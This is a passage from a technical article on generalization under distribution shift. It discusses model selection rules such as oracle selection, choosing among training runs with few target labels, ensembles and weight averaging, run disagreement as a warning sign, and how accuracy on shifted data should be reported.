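| Test-domain validation (oracle) | 68.9% | 69.2% | 2nd |

A paper that tuned IRM on the target and ordinary training on the training domains would report a 2.2-point lead for IRM. If both methods are tuned by the same rule, the gap is a point or less under either one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore argue that a training method is incomplete until its inventors specify how to select a model. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any rule.

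IRM's rise comes almost entirely from one artificial dataset, Colored MNIST, in which the relation between a digit's colour and its label changes from one domain to another. Oracle selection raised IRM's accuracy on this dataset from 51.8% to 70.2%, but raised ordinary training's only from 52.0% to 58.5%. On the other six datasets, IRM with oracle selection averages 69.0%, behind ordinary training at 70.7%, and ranks last. The change in ranking mainly shows that IRM can find a solution on Colored MNIST that there is no reason to prefer from the training domains alone.

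The benefit of target labels also varied by dataset. For ordinary training, the oracle added 5.5 points on Terra Incognita, the wildlife photographs, and 0.4 on DomainNet, a large collection of images in different styles. The rule for the expected gain predicts some variation, since labels help little when the 20 networks hardly differ on the target.

DomainBed selects among hyperparameter settings, but the networks it compares also differ in their seeds, so a setting can win because it happened to get a good seed. The leave-one-domain-out rule can't select a seed at all, because the final network is a new run on all the training domains, and the scores used to choose the setting come from other networks. A developer who uses this rule chooses only a hyperparameter setting, and the final network can still fall anywhere in the spread between runs with that setting.

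### Training different solutions and choosing with a few labels

Selection can find a good run only if the candidates include one. All 100 BERT runs failed on passives, so no validation set could have identified a good one. One response is to make the candidates differ deliberately. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) proposes DivDis, a two-stage method. The first stage trains classifiers that fit the same labelled data but make different predictions on unlabelled examples from the target. The second uses a small number of target labels to choose between them. The paper reports substantially higher performance on datasets where many different solutions fit the labelled data.

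Making the candidates different also reduces the number of labels needed to choose between them, as the stain and shape example shows. The two networks disagree on half the patches at the new hospital. Because the task has two classes, exactly one network is right on each of these patches, and the shape network is right on 97% of them. A single label from one of these patches therefore identifies the better network with 97% probability, and a majority of three labels does so more than 99% of the time.

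Two ordinary runs are much harder to rank. If they score 72% and 68% and disagree on 20% of patches, the better one is right on 12 of every 20 disagreements, and it takes about 65 labelled disagreements to choose correctly 95% of the time. Labelling random patches would take more than 300 labels, because the runs agree on four fifths of the patches and those labels don't help rank them. A developer with few labels to spend should therefore show the pathologist only patches on which the runs disagree. Those labels are good for ranking the two runs, but they give a biased estimate of either run's overall accuracy.

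The first stage has to produce the right candidate, and *Predicting is not Understanding* argues that training only two models to disagree may not be enough. Its artificial images contain four informative tiles, so two models would miss some of them. The high accuracies of its varied Camelyon17 classifiers assume a perfect choice among 12 of them, so the experiment with 1% of the target data matters to its argument.

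With more candidates, a bad one is also more likely to score well by chance. If a method produces dozens of classifiers and most are bad on the target data, one of the bad ones may score highest on a handful of labelled target examples.

### Objections to using target labels

A researcher who uses labels from the test hospital to choose among runs can claim only that the method works at hospitals that can supply labels, not at hospitals it has never seen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore don't consider this practice, called oracle selection, a valid way to run a benchmark, and they ask anyone who reports such results to mark them clearly.

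*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) extends the objection to data in which some groups of examples are rare. Choosing a model by its accuracy on the worst group can work much better than choosing by average accuracy, but it requires knowing each example's group. The paper therefore counts this as oracle selection too when a method is advertised as needing no group labels. To keep the comparison fair, it chooses models using validation data from the training distribution, but it acknowledges that this may not be the best way and describes better selection as an unsolved problem.

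A hospital that wants to install one model doesn't need to show that the model works at unseen hospitals, so labelling 100 of its own patches to choose among runs is a sensible precaution. But it might gain more by training on those labels. Adding one slide from the fifth hospital to the Camelyon17 training data raised accuracy there by 12 points, more than the expected gain from even a perfect choice among ten ordinary runs. That slide contained about 6% of the hospital's test patches, which is some 5,000 labels, so the comparison is tilted towards training. With only 100 labels, the hospital may well do better to use them to choose a run.

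Labels can be used both to train runs and to choose among them, as long as the labels for each purpose come from different slides. Runs trained with the extra slide still varied widely, and the rule would put the best of ten at about 98%, close to what ordinary runs can achieve at their own training hospitals. That estimate is probably too high, because the rule assumes a normal distribution, which accuracies so close to 100% can't follow.

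Repeated selection on the same labels also makes the selected run look better than it is. In the example with 100 target images, the run with the highest validation score out of ten has an expected score of 82% and an expected true accuracy of 78%. If all ten runs had a true accuracy of 70%, the highest score would still average 77%. With 1,000 such runs it would average about 85%, but the selected run's true accuracy would still be 70%. Comparing more checkpoints, hyperparameter settings or seeds on the same images adds to this effect.

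A developer can get an unbiased estimate of the chosen run's accuracy by testing only that run, once, on separate images. When many people must reuse one validation set, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest adding random noise to each accuracy before reporting it, a technique from differential privacy, which protects individual records. The noise makes it harder to fit a choice to the particular images, but it also lowers the correlation between validation score and true accuracy, which reduces the gain from choosing among runs.

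## Combining runs and reducing the spread

A developer who has done ten training runs can combine the resulting models instead of choosing one, or change the training recipe so that runs differ less. These methods can raise average accuracy on shifted data, reduce the spread between runs, or flag examples on which runs disagree. A method that does one of these may not do the others.

Suppose a developer deploys the majority vote of several runs in the imaginary case of cell shape and stain colour, where a run scores either 97% or 50% at the new hospital. The vote follows whichever rule most of the runs use. The table shows the average accuracy over many repetitions with fresh runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

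| Runs in the vote | 30% of runs rely on shape | 70% of runs rely on shape |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.1% (21.5) | 82.9% (21.5) |
| 5 | 57.7% (17.4) | 89.3% (17.4) |
| 25 | 50.8% (6.2) | 96.2% (6.2) |

Voting reduces the spread equally in both columns. In the first column, it does this by making nearly every result as bad as the typical run's.

*Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues, 2022) tests weight averaging on Colored MNIST, where one domain reverses the usual link between colour and label. A network that relies on colour scores about 10% in that domain, far worse than guessing. Ordinary runs chosen using labels from that domain averaged 21.5% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points over three repetitions. Averaging the weights along each run reduced the standard deviation to 0.0 and the accuracy to 10.2%.

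### Averaging predictions

A *prediction ensemble* feeds the same input to several networks and averages their outputs. With M networks, each answer takes M times the computation. For squared error, Ramé and colleagues write the expected error of an ensemble on an example as

bias² + (1/M) · variance + ((M − 1)/M) · covariance.

The bias is the difference between the correct answer and the average answer of all the runs the recipe could produce. The variance measures how much single runs vary around that average, and the covariance measures how much two members of the ensemble vary together. Adding members shrinks the variance term but doesn't change the bias.

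In the two-weight model, a run predicts d when the correct answer is 1 and the second input has flipped sign. If the initial weights have a standard deviation of 0.5, d has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.5, so the squared bias is 1 and a single run has an average squared error of 1.5. An ensemble of ten has an average squared error of 1.05, and the standard deviation of the error is about 0.45 across such ensembles, compared with 1.6 across single runs. Adding more runs cannot bring the average below 1. If only the sign of the answer matters, an ensemble does no better than a single run, because the average of ten values of d is as likely to be negative as positive, and each ensemble still gets either every shifted example right or every one wrong.

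Ensembles do better on real photographs. Ramé and colleagues trained 20 networks with different hyperparameters for each test on five DomainBed datasets. The network with the best in-distribution validation score averaged 64.6% accuracy on shifted data, and the ensemble of all 20 averaged 67.1%. On the wildlife photographs of Terra Incognita, the ensemble raised accuracy from 48.3% to 51.0%. The standard deviation fell from 0.8 to 0.5 points, a change too small to mean much with only three repetitions.

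Recent results for ensembles are mixed. In *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025), ordinary ensembles of separately trained networks had the highest average accuracy (57.1%) on the degraded images of ImageNet-C, but a more efficient method slightly beat them at the two most severe levels of damage. *Evaluating Uncertainty in Deep Gaussian Processes* (2025) reports that an ensemble was the most accurate method at every level of shift on a classification task. On a regression task, the ensemble's error hardly changed as the shift grew, but it was consistently higher than the error of the other methods.

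### Averaging weights within one run

*Weight averaging* combines the networks' weights instead of their predictions. The result is a single network, so using it takes no more compute than using the network from one run.

The weights can come from different moments of the same run. *SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) starts collecting weights when the validation loss first stops improving, adds the weights from every training step after that, stops when the loss has risen clearly above its earlier level, and averages all the collected weights. On Terra Incognita, average accuracy rose from 46.1% to 50.0%, and the standard error over three repetitions fell from 1.8 to 0.3 points. Part of the gain comes from the choice of baseline, since the 46.1% is from the original DomainBed study and Cha and colleagues' own ordinary runs reached 47.8%. The fall in variation is also uncertain, because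 with three repetitions of each method, a sixfold difference in either direction arises by chance about one time in twenty.

Cha and colleagues attribute the gain to flatness. Ordinary training tends to end near the edge of a region of low loss, and averaging moves the weights towards its centre, where a change in the data should raise the loss less. Ramé and colleagues object that the error bound behind this argument also contains the distance between the training and target distributions, which flatness does not reduce. SAM, a training method that seeks flat regions directly, averaged only 64.5% on the five datasets, compared with 66.9% for SWAD. Ramé and colleagues argue instead that weight averaging works because it approximates an ensemble.

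### Averaging weights across runs

If that explanation is right, averaging more varied networks should help more. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Model soups* by fine-tuning CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions, on ImageNet 72 times with different hyperparameters and seeds. A *uniform soup* averages the weights of all the runs. A *greedy soup* starts with the run that has the best validation score, tries adding the others in order of score, and keeps each one only if the validation accuracy of the average does not fall.

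| Model | ImageNet | Average of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single run on ImageNet | 80.4% | 47.8% |
| Second-best single run | 79.9% | 43.9% |
| Uniform soup | 80.0% | 51.5% |
| Greedy soup | 81.0% | 50.8% |
| Prediction ensemble | 81.2% | 50.8% |
| Greedy prediction ensemble | 81.9% | 49.4% |

The two best runs differ by half a point on ImageNet and by four points on the shifted sets, though some of that gap may come from their different hyperparameters. Choosing members by in-distribution accuracy helped on ImageNet but hurt on the shifted sets, for both soups and ensembles. Combining runs helped much less with a larger network, ViT-G, where the greedy soup beat the best run by only 0.3 points on the shifted sets. None of these figures measures how much one soup would differ from another made with fresh runs.

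Ramé and colleagues do report some variation across repetitions. Their method, DiWA, averages the weights of 20 runs that start from the same weights but use moderately different hyperparameters. The table compares DiWA with choosing one run and with averaging weights from different points in one run. The test data are drawings and paintings of everyday objects (the Art domain of OfficeHome) and images from one camera location in Terra Incognita. Standard deviations over three repetitions are in brackets.

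| Method | Art | Camera location |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 62.9% (1.3) | 56.3% (2.9) |
| Average along one run | 65.0% (0.2) | 53.2% (0.4) |
| Average of 20 runs | 67.3% (0.2) | 52.2% (1.8) |

On Art, averaging improved both accuracy and consistency. At the Terra Incognita camera location, it lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points, and the most consistent method was not the most accurate. Ramé and colleagues attribute the weak results on Terra Incognita to a few bad runs. Leaving such runs out, as a greedy soup does, raised accuracy at this location to 55.6%.

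### When the average of two networks fails

Averaging the weights of two runs can fail even when both runs are perfect. For example, a network with two hidden neurons can compute the absolute value of x as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Suppose the first neuron handles positive inputs in one run and negative inputs in another. The input weights are then 1 and −1 in the first run and −1 and 1 in the second. Both weights average to 0, so the combined network outputs zero for every x, whereas averaging the two runs' predictions would give the correct absolute value.

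Averaging weights requires a path of low loss between the runs' weights. Runs that start from the same pretrained network usually have one, unless the learning rate is high or the hyperparameters differ greatly. Separately pretrained networks generally don't. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that averaging independently pretrained language models gave nearly random performance, while averaging runs that continued from the same pretrained model slightly beat a prediction ensemble. Averaging doesn't always help even when runs share a starting point. In *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025), averaging across fine-tuning seeds helped in some cases, but averaging across other settings almost always did harm. *On Defining Neural Averaging* (2025) says it is still unclear why averaging weights works as well as it does.

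Averaging the weights of runs that follow different rules can fail in two ways. Some of the BERT runs fine-tuned on MNLI have loss barriers between them, so an average of two runs from different clusters would probably do worse than either, even on ordinary sentences. A developer could notice this on in-distribution data. The second kind of failure appears only on shifted data. In the two-weight model, training loss is zero everywhere on the line between runs that end at (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), but their average, (0.5, 0.5), predicts 0 when the second input flips sign. Its squared error is then 1, which is lower than the two runs' mean error of 1.36 but much higher than the better run's 0.16.

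### Disagreement as a warning

A developer can also keep the runs separate and have a person review any example on which they disagree. This requires no labels, and it can reveal problems that a single network's confidence doesn't. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) tested three seeds of a brain-tumour segmentation network on 271 artificially degraded scans. Disagreement rose by about 23% under severely uneven brightness and 31% under severe blur, while one network's confidence barely changed. But as the degradation worsened, disagreement became a poorer guide to which parts of the outline were wrong.

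Disagreement can't reveal an error that all runs share. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) defines a measure of such errors, *average wrong agreement*, which is the share of cases in which two runs give the same wrong answer, averaged over all pairs of runs. In a task with two classes, exactly one of two disagreeing runs is wrong, so

average error = wrong agreement + ½ · disagreement.

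If two runs disagree on 20% of examples, their average error is at least 10%. Disagreement doesn't set a corresponding upper limit, because the runs could give the same wrong answer on anywhere from none to all of the other 80%. On the passive sentences in HANS, the 100 BERT runs were right only about 1% of the time. Two runs with that accuracy could disagree on at most about 2% of the sentences, even though each would be wrong on about 99%.

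*Wrong Together* (2026) measures the problem for language models that simulate human responses in different countries. Although these were different models rather than seeds of one recipe, 58% of the variance of their errors was common to all of them. Overall, 63.7% of the models' comparisons were invalid, and keeping only the 80% with the least disagreement reduced this to 54.8%. That is almost the largest reduction possible from discarding 20% of the comparisons, since about 99% of those discarded were invalid if every comparison counts equally. High disagreement was therefore a reliable sign that a comparison was invalid, but low disagreement was weak evidence of validity, since more than half of the comparisons kept were still invalid.

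Researchers can train a second model to agree with the first on familiar data and disagree as much as possible on shifted data, rather than rely on chance to make models disagree. They can then use the extra disagreement to bound the first model's error. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that existing training losses can fail to maximize this disagreement, in which case the error estimate may be too low. They propose a loss that avoids this flaw.

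Baek and colleagues' method for estimating accuracy from agreement depends on a linear relation that they don't claim is universal. In *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023) work out when that relation holds in random-feature models.

### How pretraining narrows the choice

A developer can also try to make the runs reach the same solution instead of combining different ones. Pretraining may do this by giving the runs a common and better starting point. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) explains the effect with logistic regression, which classifies an input x by the sign of w · x.

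Suppose that the training inputs vary only in some directions and never in others, as when no photograph was taken at night. Each step of gradient descent adds multiples of the training inputs to w, so it can't change w in a direction that the inputs lack. If the training loss has a minimum and the learning rate is suitable, training converges to

ŵ = w* + (the part of w_init that lies outside the training directions),

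where w* depends only on the data and w_init is the vector of initial weights. The score of a new input is therefore x · w* plus x⊥ · w_init, where x⊥ is the part of x outside the training directions. For a daytime photograph x⊥ is zero, and all runs agree. For a night photograph, the second term depends on the starting point. If the initial weights are independent with a standard deviation of s, the scores of different runs have a standard deviation of s times the length of x⊥. With the same pretrained weights in every run, this falls to zero.

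The runs then agree, but their predictions are accurate only if the pretrained weights point in a useful direction. The theorem also applies only to training that has converged, and runs of deep networks differ for reasons other than their initial weights. On Camelyon17, ImageNet pretraining did not make accuracy at the new hospital predictable.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of shift. In an *out-of-support* shift, the new data include inputs that could not reasonably have come from the training distribution, such as night photographs for a model trained on daytime ones. In an *in-support* shift, only the frequency with which things occur together changes. For example, 90% of the cats in training might be indoors and 90% of the dogs outdoors, with the proportions reversed in the new data. Using the background helps a model classify the training data, and starting from better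 weights won't change that.

Their experiments support the distinction. They compared 55 pretrained networks with the accuracy line of 78 networks trained from scratch. On ImageNet-Sketch, where runs of one recipe also differ most, some pretrained networks were far above the line. On ImageNet-V2, which closely resembles ImageNet, none was more than 1.8 points above it, though one had a billion parameters and was trained on two billion captioned images. Within ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, pretraining helped much more on the pictures that least resembled ImageNet. These results are for average accuracy, not the spread between seeds. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiments, the pretrained BiT runs varied more on ObjectNet than the ResNet-50 runs did.

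### Adding the missing constraint to the data

When several solutions fit the training data equally well, adding data can rule out all but one. In the two-weight model, adding a copy of each example with the second input's sign flipped leaves only one perfect solution, (1, 0), and long enough training reaches it from any starting weights. A well-chosen data augmentation works the same way, and colour jitter had a similar effect on Camelyon17.

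Cohen-Wang and colleagues built a small dataset for recognising blond hair. In CelebA, a large collection of celebrity portraits, 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond, so networks learn to use gender as a clue. The researchers took 32 portraits of women and made a second version of each with the hair colour changed. Fine-tuning a pretrained network on these 64 images made it more robust than fine-tuning it on all of CelebA. Networks trained from scratch needed many more edited images to reach similar accuracy, which suggests that pretraining and the edited images helped with different parts of the problem.

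To improve accuracy on shifted data, an augmentation has to vary the right features of the images. In experiments on PACS by Cha and colleagues, CutMix, which pastes a piece of one image into another, raised in-distribution accuracy from 96.6% to 97.6% but lowered shifted accuracy from 85.3% to 83.8%. A developer who judged CutMix by in-distribution accuracy would have adopted it. It did not change the variation across repetitions.

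Data from more hospitals, cameras or laboratories can constrain a model in ways that its designers did not think of. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' linear model, when a source varies in a new direction, the initial weights no longer determine what the model learns in that direction. But Koh and colleagues found that three methods that used hospital labels did not help on Camelyon17.

In *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, Slavutsky and Blei (2026) let each training source shift all scores up or down by its own random amount, and average over these amounts when fitting the network. They tested the method on predicting whether molecules with unfamiliar core structures are active in four laboratory tests.

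| Laboratory test | Ordinary training | IRM | Random shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 588342 | 81.0% (18.8) | 86.2% (7.0) | 90.8% (0.7) |
| 686979 | 79.0% (3.6) | 72.1% (15.1) | 82.8% (0.0) |
| 504332 | 64.9% (25.2) | 65.3% (18.6) | 86.6% (0.0) |
| 686978 | 65.4% (20.4) | 72.7% (3.0) | 77.1% (0.2) |

IRM was worse and less consistent than ordinary training on the second test. The new method looks better and more consistent on all four tests, but identical accuracy in every repetition could also come from a network that gives every molecule the more common label. The published Brier scores (the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome) don't rule this out. If 13.4% of the molecules in the third test were active, predicting a 13.4% chance for each would give an accuracy of 86.6% and a Brier score of 0.116. The method's score was 0.120. The same calculation also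 gives results close to the method's on the other three tests. AUC would show whether the networks can distinguish active molecules from inactive ones.

Slavutsky and Blei also report that their method had the highest accuracy of those they compared on unseen Camelyon17 hospitals. With two classes, the method's prediction at a new hospital doesn't depend on the random shift, so it can't correct a misplaced threshold there, and any gain has to come from better features.

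### Reporting accuracy on shifted data

Published figures often don't show whether a method improved the average, reduced the spread or did neither. The number after a "±" is a standard error in Cha and colleagues' results but a standard deviation in Ramé and colleagues', and for the same three repetitions the standard deviation is 1.7 times as large. Both groups also changed the data split along with the seed from one repetition to the next. A report should therefore give the number of runs and list what differed between them, including whether they shared pretrained weights.

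A report on several runs should give each run's accuracy, both in distribution and on the shifted data. Ten runs with a mean of 70% on the shifted data and a standard deviation of about 6 points could be nine runs at 72% and one at 52%, or ten runs spread evenly from 61% to 79%. In the first case the developer needs a way to catch an occasional failure, and in the second the training recipe as a whole is unreliable.

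The share of the variance that comes from test-set noise matters just as much. It was negligible for the official Camelyon17 baseline but made up nearly all the variance across Jordan's ResNet-18 runs on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Readers can calculate this share if researchers publish which examples each run got right. For ten runs on the 85,054 Camelyon17 test patches, this record takes up about 100 kilobytes, and readers also need a list of which slide each patch came from.

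Each result should be reported with its selection rule, including which data were used to choose the hyperparameters, stopping point and runs, how many candidates there were, and whether any labels came from the target data. For ensembles and weight averages, the rule should also include how the members were chosen. Measuring the spread of these methods requires several combinations, each made from fresh runs. For example, twenty runs merged into one network give only one result.
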